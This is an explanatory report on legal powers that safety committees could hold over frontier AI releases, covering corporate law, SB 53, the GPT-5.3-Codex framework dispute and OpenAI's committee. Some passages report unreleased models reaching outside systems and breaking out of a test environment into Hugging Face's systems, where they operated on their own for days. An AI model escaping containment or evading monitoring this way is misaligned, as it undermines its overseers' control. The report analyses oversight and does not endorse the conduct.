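# Veto, delay and escalation powers for safety committees over AI model releases

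## What a safety committee is and what powers a law could give it

A safety committee is a body inside an AI developer, usually a group of its directors, that reviews the safety of new models before the company releases them. It mainly reviews frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, which laws usually define by the computing power used to train them. Leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic already give certain committees, officers or boards some say over releases. They describe these roles in a safety framework, a published document that lists the risks the company tests for and the safeguards it requires before release.

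A safety committee's power over a release it objects to can range from giving an opinion that management can ignore to forbidding the release. No enacted law appears to give an AI developer's internal committee the power to forbid a release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet California's frontier AI statute and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, refers readers to the company's voluntary framework for details of who decides on deployment.

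Any power of this kind faces two tests. The first is whether it holds under release-date pressure, when the company wants to ship on schedule and a rival is about to ship too. The second is whether it is enforceable, meaning that a court would act if management ignored the committee.

### From a trained model to a launch

A company can use a model long before the public sees it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's path into research, internal deployment (use inside the company that built the model) and external deployment. Management can halt work at any of these stages. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a phase of training in which a model learns from feedback on its own attempts. An unreleased model had reached outside systems during an internal cybersecurity test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI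 Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cited early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. By September OpenAI was arguing, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

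Models are tested before launch. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, staff run automated evaluations on every covered model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model crosses a danger threshold, a Safeguards Report follows. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also names outside groups that now assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Testers produce the evidence that would justify stopping a release, but people at a higher level decide whether to stop it.

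At OpenAI the reports go to a Safety Advisory Group, which can recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation or find the safeguards inadequate. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without it. Under the framework, the group has no ability to "filibuster". The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the go/no-go decision, which the board of directors may reverse. OpenAI (2025) described the board's Safety and Security Committee as able to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved.

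Anthropic arranges the steps differently. Under the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff experts draft a risk report every three to six months and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what follows for deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees with the power to elect directors, are normally told afterwards. But both must approve the report if the argument for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, meaning that the company's models add little to the dangers that other AI systems pose anyway. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts this as an additional oversight commitment for special cases. The approval requirement is close to a veto, but the trust's share of it depends on a policy that the board can amend after consulting the trust.

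Safety committees also differ in who sits on them. At G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, the Frontier AI Governance Board consists of the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the Head of Responsible AI, the Head of Technology Risk and the General Counsel, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). A board made up of managers like this may know the models well, but its members work for the people whose launch they would have to stop.

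Launch is the last point at which anyone can stop a release. An open-weight release, in which the company publishes the model's parameters for download, cannot be reversed, because nobody can recall the copies. A power that begins only at public launch also does not cover internal deployment. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate their own research, with limited outside oversight. What a committee can stop therefore depends heavily on how the law defines release, and that definition was disputed in the case of the Microsoft–OpenAI Deployment Safety Board.

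Both companies' frameworks openly make allowance for pressure over release dates. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally, because if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without them, provided that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, that OpenAI announces it and that OpenAI remains more protective than the rival. Companies can still tighten safeguards near a launch. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) classed Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, which called for stronger safeguards under its framework. In that case, though, OpenAI was applying its own rule, and a law that empowers a committee is meant for cases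 in which management would prefer not to do so.

### Five powers

Suppose a company plans to launch a model on 1 June. On 25 May its safety committee of three directors reads the risk report and objects, because testers got past the safeguard that is meant to stop the model from helping with biological weapons, and engineers need three weeks to repair it. A rival will launch on 8 June.

**Advisory review** is a right to be consulted and to give an opinion that management may ignore. The chief executive can read the committee's objection, disagree and launch on 1 June without breaking a rule. The committee leaves at most a written record, which may matter if something later goes wrong.

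**Comply-or-explain** is a duty either to follow the committee's recommendation or to state publicly why not. The chief executive can wait for the repair, or launch on 1 June and publish the reasons. Having to admit publicly that the company knew the safeguard failed may be enough to persuade the chief executive to delay. But the company may instead publish a vague statement that the residual risk is acceptable and release the model on schedule. A law can make vague explanations harder to give by specifying what an explanation must contain.

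With a **suspensory hold**, the committee can stop a release for a limited time or until a stated condition is met. If the limit is thirty days, the launch date passes and the rival ships first, but the engineers finish around 15 June and the committee lifts the hold. If the repair fails, the outcome depends on the default on expiry, the rule for what happens when the deadline passes without a decision. The default may let the company launch on 24 June with the hole still open, or it may keep the release barred, which makes the hold nearly a veto. A hold that lapses after two days may be weaker than a good duty to explain, so the order of strength is only rough.

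A **binding veto** lets the committee forbid a release indefinitely, and management cannot lawfully override it. If the engineers finish on 15 June and the committee still finds the safeguard too weak, the model stays unreleased. The two sides may then reach deadlock, a lasting disagreement that neither can end alone. Management can improve the model, try to persuade the committee, or try to change its membership.

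An **override notice** is a required report telling a regulator that the company has released, or is about to release, a model over the committee's objection. It supplements the other powers. If it is added to advisory review, the chief executive can still launch on 1 June, but the regulator learns of the objection. If the notice is due five days before launch, a regulator with powers of its own has time to use them. If it is due after an open-weight release, the regulator can no longer undo the release by the time it is notified. The notice also works with a hold that the full board can vote to end early. It adds little to a true veto, because no lawful override exists and the company would be reporting its own violation.

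In April 2023, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier set out an early version of these options in *How to design an AI ethics board*, which covers not only release committees but any collective body meant to promote ethical behaviour at an AI company. They considered the deployment decision one of the most important points at which to intervene, and suggested that a board might be able to veto or at least delay it. They thought that whether a board's decisions could bind the company depended mainly on the board's legal structure. An external board, which is a separate legal entity, can have a contract that makes its decisions binding and sets penalties for breach. The contract can also allow the company's directors to override the board under set conditions, for example if they reach the same voting majority as the board did. They thought it "very difficult, if not impossible" to give an internal board's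 decisions legal force, since senior management or the directors can disband it at will. The only ethics board they found with binding powers was Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on Facebook and Instagram content, not model releases.

Schuett and colleagues also listed four ways to put pressure on a company without going to court: publishing the objection, resigning, staff threatening to leave, and shareholder activism. The record they gave is discouraging. Nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes tasers, resigned after the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them, and the board in effect ceased to exist. Schuett and colleagues also noted that a company can hand over information late or bury the important part in a long document, and that a board will tend to do nothing if it cannot meet at short notice or needs a very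 large majority to act. Any of these problems could keep a committee from acting before a launch date. In the invented case, a week's delay in sending the risk report would have used up all the committee's time.

Their pessimism about internal boards is about what a company can impose on itself. A statute could change that conclusion, and company law is the reason one would be needed.

### Who can take a committee's power away

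Delaware's rules matter most here because many large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated there. Under section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board of directors manages the company or directs its management, unless the statute or the company's charter (its certificate of incorporation) provides otherwise. The board may set up committees of one or more directors, which can exercise nearly all the board's powers, but only to the extent that a board resolution or the bylaws allow. A group of employees or outside experts is not a board committee in this sense.

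A board that gives a committee powers by resolution can normally revoke them the same way. *Understanding Executive Committees in Delaware Corporations*, a guide on an incorporation service's website, states that the full board can overrule an executive committee. The guide is a modest source, but its conclusion follows because the committee gets its power from the board. A committee also cannot entrench itself, because the statute bars committees from amending the bylaws.

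Powers set out in a company's charter are more durable, because changing a charter normally takes a shareholder vote as well as a board decision. A charter can give some of the board's powers to other people, or give particular directors extra votes that also count in committee. But shareholders with a majority of the votes can usually remove directors without giving a reason, so they can replace the committee's members without changing its powers. A contract can also limit the board's powers, though how far is disputed. In the Moelis case, Vice Chancellor Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery wrote that where market practice conflicts with section 141(a), the statute prevails. OpenAI's committee has a different sort of agreement in the background. The campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) says the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions when they let the company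 restructure.

A statute can go further than any of these. It could give the committee a power that the board cannot revoke, and forbid the company to dismiss members during a review.

### What a court can do

Courts rarely ask whether a launch was wise. *The Delaware Way*, Delaware Corporate Law's official state guide, says the state defers to the business judgment of directors who act loyally and carefully. A claim that the invented company launched too early would therefore probably fail. A claim that it launched during a lawful hold would be much stronger, because the judge could decide it by checking the rule and the dates, without assessing biological risk.

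The mildest remedy is a declaration, a court ruling on who holds which right. It doesn't order anyone to do anything, but a company will often stop if it and its business partners know on 28 May that it has no authority to launch. An injunction orders someone to do or stop doing something, and anyone who disobeys it risks punishment for contempt of court. This is the remedy that matters for a hold or a veto, and the court must grant it before 1 June. Under a comply-or-explain power, an injunction could compel the company to publish its reasons, but the model would stay on sale. Under a purely advisory power, a court could at most order the company to consult the committee.

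Penalties and damages come after the event. The law fixes or caps the size of a penalty, and a regulator or prosecutor usually asks for it. If the penalty is smaller than the value of launching a week before a rival, management can treat it as a cost of the launch. Damages suit this situation badly because they compensate a person for a proven loss. The committee has lost no money, and the people a dangerous model might harm may not know it yet. Schuett and colleagues thought contractual liability was the worst legal consequence a company would face for defying an external ethics board. That is too pessimistic where a judge is willing to enforce the contract by injunction, but a judge does not have to do so. A statute that expressly provides for an injunction removes much of the doubt.

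A board committee is not a legal person separate from the company, so unless the law also names who may sue (the committee's members, a shareholder or a regulator), a clear breach may never reach a judge. The hypothetical committee has seven days between its objection and the launch to find a lawyer, establish that it may sue and obtain an order.

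## The UK governance code and California's SB 53: explaining instead of complying

A duty to explain can work without a judge if somebody reads the explanation and has the power to respond. The longest record of such a duty comes from the UK Corporate Governance Code, a set of standards for the boards of listed companies that descends from the Cadbury Committee's 1992 report. That record doesn't involve AI, so it is only an analogy for AI developers. California took a different approach in 2025 with SB 53, a law under which AI developers write their own safety rules and can be fined for breaking them.

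### How the UK code works

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which oversees British auditors and company reporting, writes the code. The listing rules of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the markets regulator, require commercial companies in London's main listing category, including foreign ones, to report against it. In its annual report, a company must describe how it has applied the code's broad principles and state whether it complied with the detailed provisions throughout the year. If it did not, it must say which provisions it departed from, for how long and why.

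A company does not need anyone's permission to depart from the code. In *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2021), the FRC advised companies that do so to explain the background, give a convincing reason, describe the risks the departure creates and, if the departure is temporary, give a date for ending it.

A company that gives a poor explanation faces few automatic consequences. The FRC can criticise the explanation in a review but cannot fine the company for it. The FCA can act against a missing or misleading statement, but it leaves shareholders to judge the company's reasons. Shareholders can press the board in private or vote against directors, who under the code should stand for re-election every year. If a fifth or more of the votes go against a board recommendation, the company should say how it will find out why, and publish an update within six months.

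Marks & Spencer tested this in 2008, when it made its chief executive, Stuart Rose, executive chairman. The code advises against combining the two jobs and against promoting a chief executive to chair. The company wrote to shareholders with its reasons, some large investors objected in public, and Rose took the post anyway. A year later, a resolution calling for an independent chair received more than a third of the votes but did not pass.

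One provision in the code's 2018 edition comes closer to a safety committee's position. If a board rejected its audit committee's advice on which outside auditor to appoint, the annual report was supposed to include the committee's own statement of its recommendation and the board's reasons for disagreeing. Shareholders were also supposed to receive that statement before they voted on the appointment. A law on AI releases could copy both disclosures, so that management could not soften a safety committee's objection by paraphrasing it.

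### How often companies explain badly

Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010), in *Corporate governance in the UK*, followed 245 non-financial companies from the FTSE 350, an index of large British listed firms, between 1998 and 2004. Compliance rose over the period, but companies gave no explanation in about one in six cases of non-compliance, and many of the explanations they did give were stock phrases. The researchers concluded that shareholders did little to police the explanations.

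Weak explanations are also common outside Britain. In a 2009 study for the European Commission, RiskMetrics and others judged only 39% of explanations from listed companies in 18 countries sufficiently informative. In Britain, the FRC still finds boilerplate and undisclosed departures in its own recent reviews, which typically sample about 100 annual reports.

There is still a case for this flexibility. Arcot and Bruno found in *One Size Does Not Fit All, After All* (2007) that companies with good, specific reasons for departing from the code performed better than those that complied in full. AI developers may sometimes have similarly good reasons to release a model that a committee opposes, and a duty to explain would let them do so.

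Explanations under the UK code go to shareholders who have votes and time to respond, but both advantages would be missing at an AI launch. An annual report can appear months after the decision it explains. That delay matters less for the choice of a chairman than for a model that users can reach the same day. An AI company's shareholders may also gain from an early launch, while most of the people a dangerous model could hurt have no vote in the company. An explanation would therefore have to go to a regulator or the public before the launch to do much good.

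### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, places its main duties on large frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must write, publish and comply with a safety framework for catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

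The law lists ten subjects for the framework. They include the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the review of safeguards before the company deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house, and "internal governance practices" to make sure this happens. The company decides what to promise on each subject. This is the main difference from the UK code, where the FRC sets the standard and a company can only explain why it fell short.

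SB 53 also contains a weak duty to explain. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. That clause requires no approval or waiting period, so a developer could apparently loosen a promise, launch a model and justify the change weeks later. The developer must also publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments, but can wait until deployment to do so. A separate rule bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

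Morrison Foerster's *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation* (2025) explains that a developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and that only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. Legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Fines for several violations could add up, but each would be at most 0.2% of the developer's annual revenue.

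Members of an overruled safety committee cannot enforce the framework themselves. But employees who work on serious safety risks can report a violation to the Attorney General, and SB 53 bars the company from retaliating. These provisions would help a committee of staff experts more than one of outside directors, who are not normally employees.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act of 2026 follow the same pattern. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, both give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, where California generally allows 15 days, and both raise the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois also requires independent audits. None of the three laws appears to require an internal safety committee.

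A committee's veto could gain legal force indirectly. If a developer's SB 53 framework said that no model would be released without the committee's consent, releasing one without it would violate the framework, and the Attorney General could sue. But no developer has to include such a clause, and a developer that did could later remove it.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public argument over whether a developer had broken its own framework began within weeks of SB 53 taking effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI announced in the accompanying safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), that it was treating the model as High for cybersecurity, the lower of two danger levels in its Preparedness Framework. This was the first launch to receive that label. OpenAI was not certain that the model belonged at that level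 but could not rule it out.

For a model at that level, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. Misalignment means that a model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or evading monitoring. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place and had therefore violated SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

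In its answer, OpenAI cited the phrase "in conjunction with" from the next column of the same table. That column warns that a model with High cyber skills in conjunction with long-range autonomy might get around the controls that OpenAI relies on to track every other risk. Long-range autonomy means the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. OpenAI wrote that it had always meant the safeguards to apply only when a model had both abilities, but it conceded that the wording was ambiguous and promised to clarify it. Since the company judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, it saw no breach.

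The text supports the critics' interpretation, because the condition about autonomy appears in the description of the risk but not in the requirement itself. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, gave the same interpretation long before anyone had a stake in the answer, though it added "probably". Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had sponsored SB 53, wrote on X that he saw no ambiguity.

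OpenAI's position makes more sense in substance. An appendix to its framework lists several ways to show that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm, including showing that it cannot act autonomously. On that view, a model without long-range autonomy could have met the requirement. But the appendix suggests autonomy evaluations as evidence, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust ones. It relied instead on substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The same system card reports that testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still finding new results after tens of hours of analysis. This makes it harder to accept a confident denial of long-range autonomy, although it does not prove that the model has long-range autonomy as OpenAI defines it.

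OpenAI had also monitored its internal use of the model only after the fact, and it wrote that this would not be adequate for a formal report on internal deployment risks. If the critics read the requirement correctly, OpenAI had already conceded much of their case. Good faith would be a limited defence, because SB 53's good-faith exception covers misleading statements, not failures to follow the framework.

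No court has settled the question. In February the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny an investigation, and no public action over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed. The dispute resumed in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The models reportedly operated on their own for days. In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026), Midas's founder argued that the excuse about autonomy no longer applied and asked where the safeguards were.

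Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company in mid-November. The office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) says the suit accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. According to ABC 10 News San Diego's *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026), the suit also calls the company a public nuisance. That is a general legal claim that does not depend on SB 53. The state acted within weeks of a serious incident, but it had not visibly responded to a disputed reading of a safety promise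 in the nine months since the Codex launch.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

Between the Codex dispute and the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI changed which document SB 53 requires it to follow. In February the Midas Project had treated the Preparedness Framework as that document. On 28 May OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework and designated it as its framework under the California law. Not For Private Gain, whose authors include Calvin, called the new framework a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework and pointed to four differences.

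| Subject | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches the highest danger level | OpenAI halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards | No explicit duty to halt development |
| Outside testing | OpenAI will work with third parties if it decides a launch warrants it and they are available | OpenAI "may solicit" outside input |
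| Safety Advisory Group | Determines whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether safeguards suffice, then advises leadership | Makes recommendations that inform OpenAI's justification for accepting a risk |
| Internal use | Includes major new agentic systems used only inside the company | Mainly external deployment; internal use "in some cases" |

The first difference is the most serious. OpenAI carried the old definition of Critical cyber capability into the new document almost word for word, as "Tier 3", but left out the instruction to halt. That leaves a general commitment not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. The second difference is smaller than the critics imply, because the old promise already depended on OpenAI's view of what a launch warranted.

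A fifth difference is that the new framework has no equivalent of the rule at issue in the February dispute, which required misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal deployment of a model with High cyber capability. If OpenAI released a similar model today, the Midas Project could not bring the same complaint under the framework that now applies.

The new framework is broader than the Preparedness Framework in some respects. It covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped from the Preparedness Framework, and it has its own risk tiers for loss of control, though OpenAI describes much of this work as exploratory. It also applies to disasters causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, while the Preparedness Framework covers those causing thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness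 Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. This fairly describes two documents with different purposes, but the arrangement also lets a company keep its most demanding promises outside the document that exposes it to fines.

### Whether fines shrink promises

Under SB 53, a developer can be penalized for breaking a specific promise but not for making a vague one, so each precise commitment adds legal risk. A lawyer reviewing a draft would have reason to replace "will" with "may". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, gives xAI as an example of how little the law requires, since the company complies with a "barebones" framework that describes its practices in general terms, and California has no realistic way to make it write a better one.

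OpenAI's switch is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it. The company also wrote the new framework to satisfy the European Union's code of practice, no public evidence shows that the Codex complaint influenced the drafting, and one company is a small sample. Still, a safety committee should expect the same pressure on any clause that gives it power. Management would have a reason to describe the committee's role loosely or in a different document. OpenAI's new framework already leaves the details of deployment decisions to the older, voluntary document.

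A modest promise backed by a penalty may be worth more than an ambitious one that the company can reinterpret at will. The ban on misleading statements also covers what a developer says about managing catastrophic risk outside its framework. A company that advertised a strict voluntary policy while knowingly ignoring it could therefore still face a penalty, though this would be harder to prove than a missed safeguard.

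The problem is that companies choose what their safety frameworks contain, and lawmakers can correct this without giving up the fines. Bullock points out that the Great American AI Act, a congressional discussion draft from June 2026, would have let the US Commerce Department set the "minimum quality" of safety frameworks. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the draft would also have let federal and state attorneys general seek injunctions. New York's financial regulator already has some power to make rules under the RAISE Act, though Bullock doubts that it could supervise Californian software companies as closely as a federal department could. He is also sceptical of the Illinois audits, because the developer pays the auditor and can hire a more lenient one.

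A statute could set two minimum requirements for how a developer deals with its safety committee. The developer would have to give the committee the risk report a fixed number of days before launch. If management rejected the committee's advice, the developer would also have to publish the committee's objection and a specific reply before releasing the model. The developer could not avoid these duties through the wording of its own policies, and a court could check whether it had published both documents without deciding who was right about the risk.

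## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee: a power to halt releases held by agreement

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a committee of directors, can already halt the release of a model, which is a stronger power than a right to publish its objection. The current form of that power comes from promises OpenAI made in October 2025, when it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose its restructuring.

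### From adviser to overseer

On 28 May 2024, OpenAI announced that it had set up the committee and had begun training its next frontier model (OpenAI, 2024). At first the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Its members were four directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, and five senior employees, including the chief scientist and the head of preparedness. Management therefore had a large say in the advice the board would receive about management's own launches.

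Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined the committee in June. OpenAI later added Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. In September 2024 OpenAI turned the group into an "independent Board oversight committee" chaired by Kolter, and Altman left it. Management would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and the members could delay a launch until the company had dealt with their concerns. They had already reviewed the safety assessment of o1, which OpenAI released that month.

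The September announcement left unclear whether the committee could delay a launch by itself, because it said the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board". The word "independent" also overstated the committee's separation from the board. Although Peters, in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board that can stop its model releases* (2024), compared the committee with Meta's Oversight Board, every member was also a director of OpenAI. The full board had defined the committee's powers in a written resolution dated 15 September 2024, which OpenAI has not published. Nothing public suggests that the board could not have withdrawn those powers by passing another resolution.

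### What OpenAI promised California

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and state attorneys general supervise charities, so they had leverage when OpenAI wanted to turn its business arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. OpenAI's first proposal, in December 2024, would have left the nonprofit to run charitable projects with no role in AI safety, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). Under the final deal, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the sole power to appoint the company's directors and holds a stake then worth about $130 billion.

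The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, sets out the committee's powers. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced very similar commitments the next day.

Paragraph 8 says the company's charter must require directors to consider only the mission in safety and security matters, and to disregard stockholders' financial interests. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The same rule applies to the committee's members. A director who voted to launch a model early to meet a revenue target would breach the rule, but the breach would be hard to prove. Directors rarely record such a motive, and a director could sincerely argue that beating a less careful rival to market serves the mission.

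Paragraph 9 keeps the committee inside the Foundation and requires the Foundation and the company to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. An approval right is more useful near a launch date than a right to object. When a committee can only object, the company may launch unless the members act in time, so a late risk report helps management. An approval right makes the launch wait for the report.

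Paragraph 9 is less firm than this suggests. The approval right must be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", and the only practice OpenAI had described publicly was a power to delay releases, though the committee might have to share that power with the full board. The Attorney General must promptly receive the contract and any material amendment, but the public has not seen the contract.

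Paragraph 10 requires the committee's chair to sit on the Foundation's board and not on the company's. The chair may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees as an observer, and must receive the information the company's directors regularly receive, plus any other information they are given about AI safety. These rules apply only to the chair, so the other members may sit on both boards. If management keeps an incident from the company's directors, paragraph 10 does not entitle the chair to hear about it.

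Paragraph 11 lets the committee require the company to reduce a risk by any measure "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if the model falls within the risk thresholds that OpenAI has set for itself. The committee therefore does not have to show that a release would breach OpenAI's framework before stopping it. This matters because a company can usually find a reading of its framework that permits a launch, as OpenAI did when critics objected to GPT-5.3-Codex. On paper, the committee has a binding veto, which goes well beyond the power to delay that OpenAI described in 2024.

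Paragraph 11 also requires the Foundation to give the Attorney General advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. It sets no minimum notice period, whereas paragraph 19 requires 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents to a change in the company's mission or control.

No clause requires OpenAI to give notice of an override. The memorandum gives management no right to override the committee, but management could still launch a model the committee had halted. The Foundation's board could also overrule the committee on a single release without changing its written powers. OpenAI could argue that it doesn't have to report either event because neither changes the committee's authority. The Attorney General's staff might hear of an override at one of their meetings with the company's senior executives, who must be available quarterly and more often as needed.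 But unless someone asked for an extra meeting, the model could have been on sale for weeks by then.

Paragraph 24 sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, whose jurisdiction both sides accept. Paragraph 27 prevents OpenAI from ending the agreement without the Attorney General's written consent. That makes the committee's power much harder to remove than one that rests on a board resolution, although a future attorney general could consent to ending the agreement. The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach and does not specify whether a court should grant an injunction.

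### Two formal requests for delay

The best evidence of how the committee has used its power is Kolter's testimony on 12 May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, the case in which Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, accused it of breaching a charitable trust. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, Kolter said that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for information or more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority. Lopatto and Field also reported the formal delays in their trial coverage for The Verge.

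This is a better record than that of Axon's ethics board, whose members resigned after the company went ahead without consulting them. Kolter testified under oath, though he was describing his own committee's work in a case where OpenAI was a defendant. His testimony suggests that management believes it has to satisfy the committee's requests before a launch.

The quoted testimony does not name the models or state how long the delays were or how close each launch was. It also gives no dates, so both formal requests may have come before the 2025 agreements. Kolter spoke of requests, not orders, and if management accepted them without complaint, nobody has yet seen what happens when it refuses. The testimony is good evidence of a temporary hold that management chose to respect, but not that a binding veto would survive a dispute.

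Delays caused by requests for data may matter more in practice than the power to order a halt. A committee that has to finish its review before launch can slow a release by asking a reasonable question, without accusing anyone of recklessness or voting to defy the chief executive. Part-time directors are more likely to do this than to order a halt. But management can end the delay by supplying the data, and if the answer is unsatisfactory, the members still have to decide whether to halt the release.

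### The critics' case and OpenAI's answers

Not For Private Gain acknowledges that the committee has delayed releases, but is mainly concerned that the members lack the time, staff and independence to oversee the company properly. All of them are part-time directors, and in September 2026 the campaign found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires only that March, for grantmaking and general operations, and still had no chief executive.

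Paragraph 13 of the memorandum could help with this. It obliges the company to provide, without charge, the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable. The clause does not mention the committee, but the board could use it to get the committee staff. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the deal, overstates the clause by treating it as a duty to staff the committee.

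OpenAI's clearest answer on staffing came at the trial, where Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the Foundation as a grantmaking organisation. Kolter testified about the company's safety teams, and Lopatto and Field put the number of people working on safety at about 200. It makes sense for a committee to use these employees' expertise, since a small separate staff could not repeat all their tests. But the employees report to the managers whose launch the committee may have to stop, so its members need some way to check what they are told.

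This channel can fail if employees are afraid to use it. In autumn 2026, three dismissed employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote a letter to the committee, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, saying that their firing had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work openly with outside experts. Two of the three had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. They acknowledged that different versions of events were circulating, and theirs is only one side of the dispute. Even so, a committee without its own staff has particular reason to worry if safety employees think they could be fired for speaking candidly.

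The second complaint is about independence. When Not For Private Gain published its September review, nine of the Foundation's ten directors also sat on the company's board. They must attend annual training on their separate duties to the Foundation and the company, which may make them more aware of the conflict but does not remove it. The campaign also counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. One was Adam D'Angelo, a founding member of the committee, whose company Quora runs Poe, a chatbot platform that is a large OpenAI customer.

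The Foundation itself will receive additional shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and Not For Private Gain raised the concern in 2025 that this would bias the committee towards speed. Paragraph 8 forbids members from considering the stockholders' financial interests when they decide on safety, and no public evidence shows that the prospect of additional shares has affected a decision. The overlap between the boards is a more serious problem, because most of the people who would have to defend the committee against the company also help to run the company.

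Outsiders also cannot tell how far the committee's power extends. Its approval right depends on the phrase "safety and security", which OpenAI has not publicly defined. Kolter, the committee's chair, said in an Associated Press interview carried by Fortune (2025) that the panel was concerned with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", not only existential dangers. His view would carry weight inside OpenAI, but a judge would look at the contract. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish the relevant wording and the September 2024 resolution, and OpenAI does not appear to have done so. The campaign also noted that the company's Preparedness Framework, unchanged since April 2025, did not mention the committee's power to require safeguards or stop a deployment.

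### Whether the power reached testing

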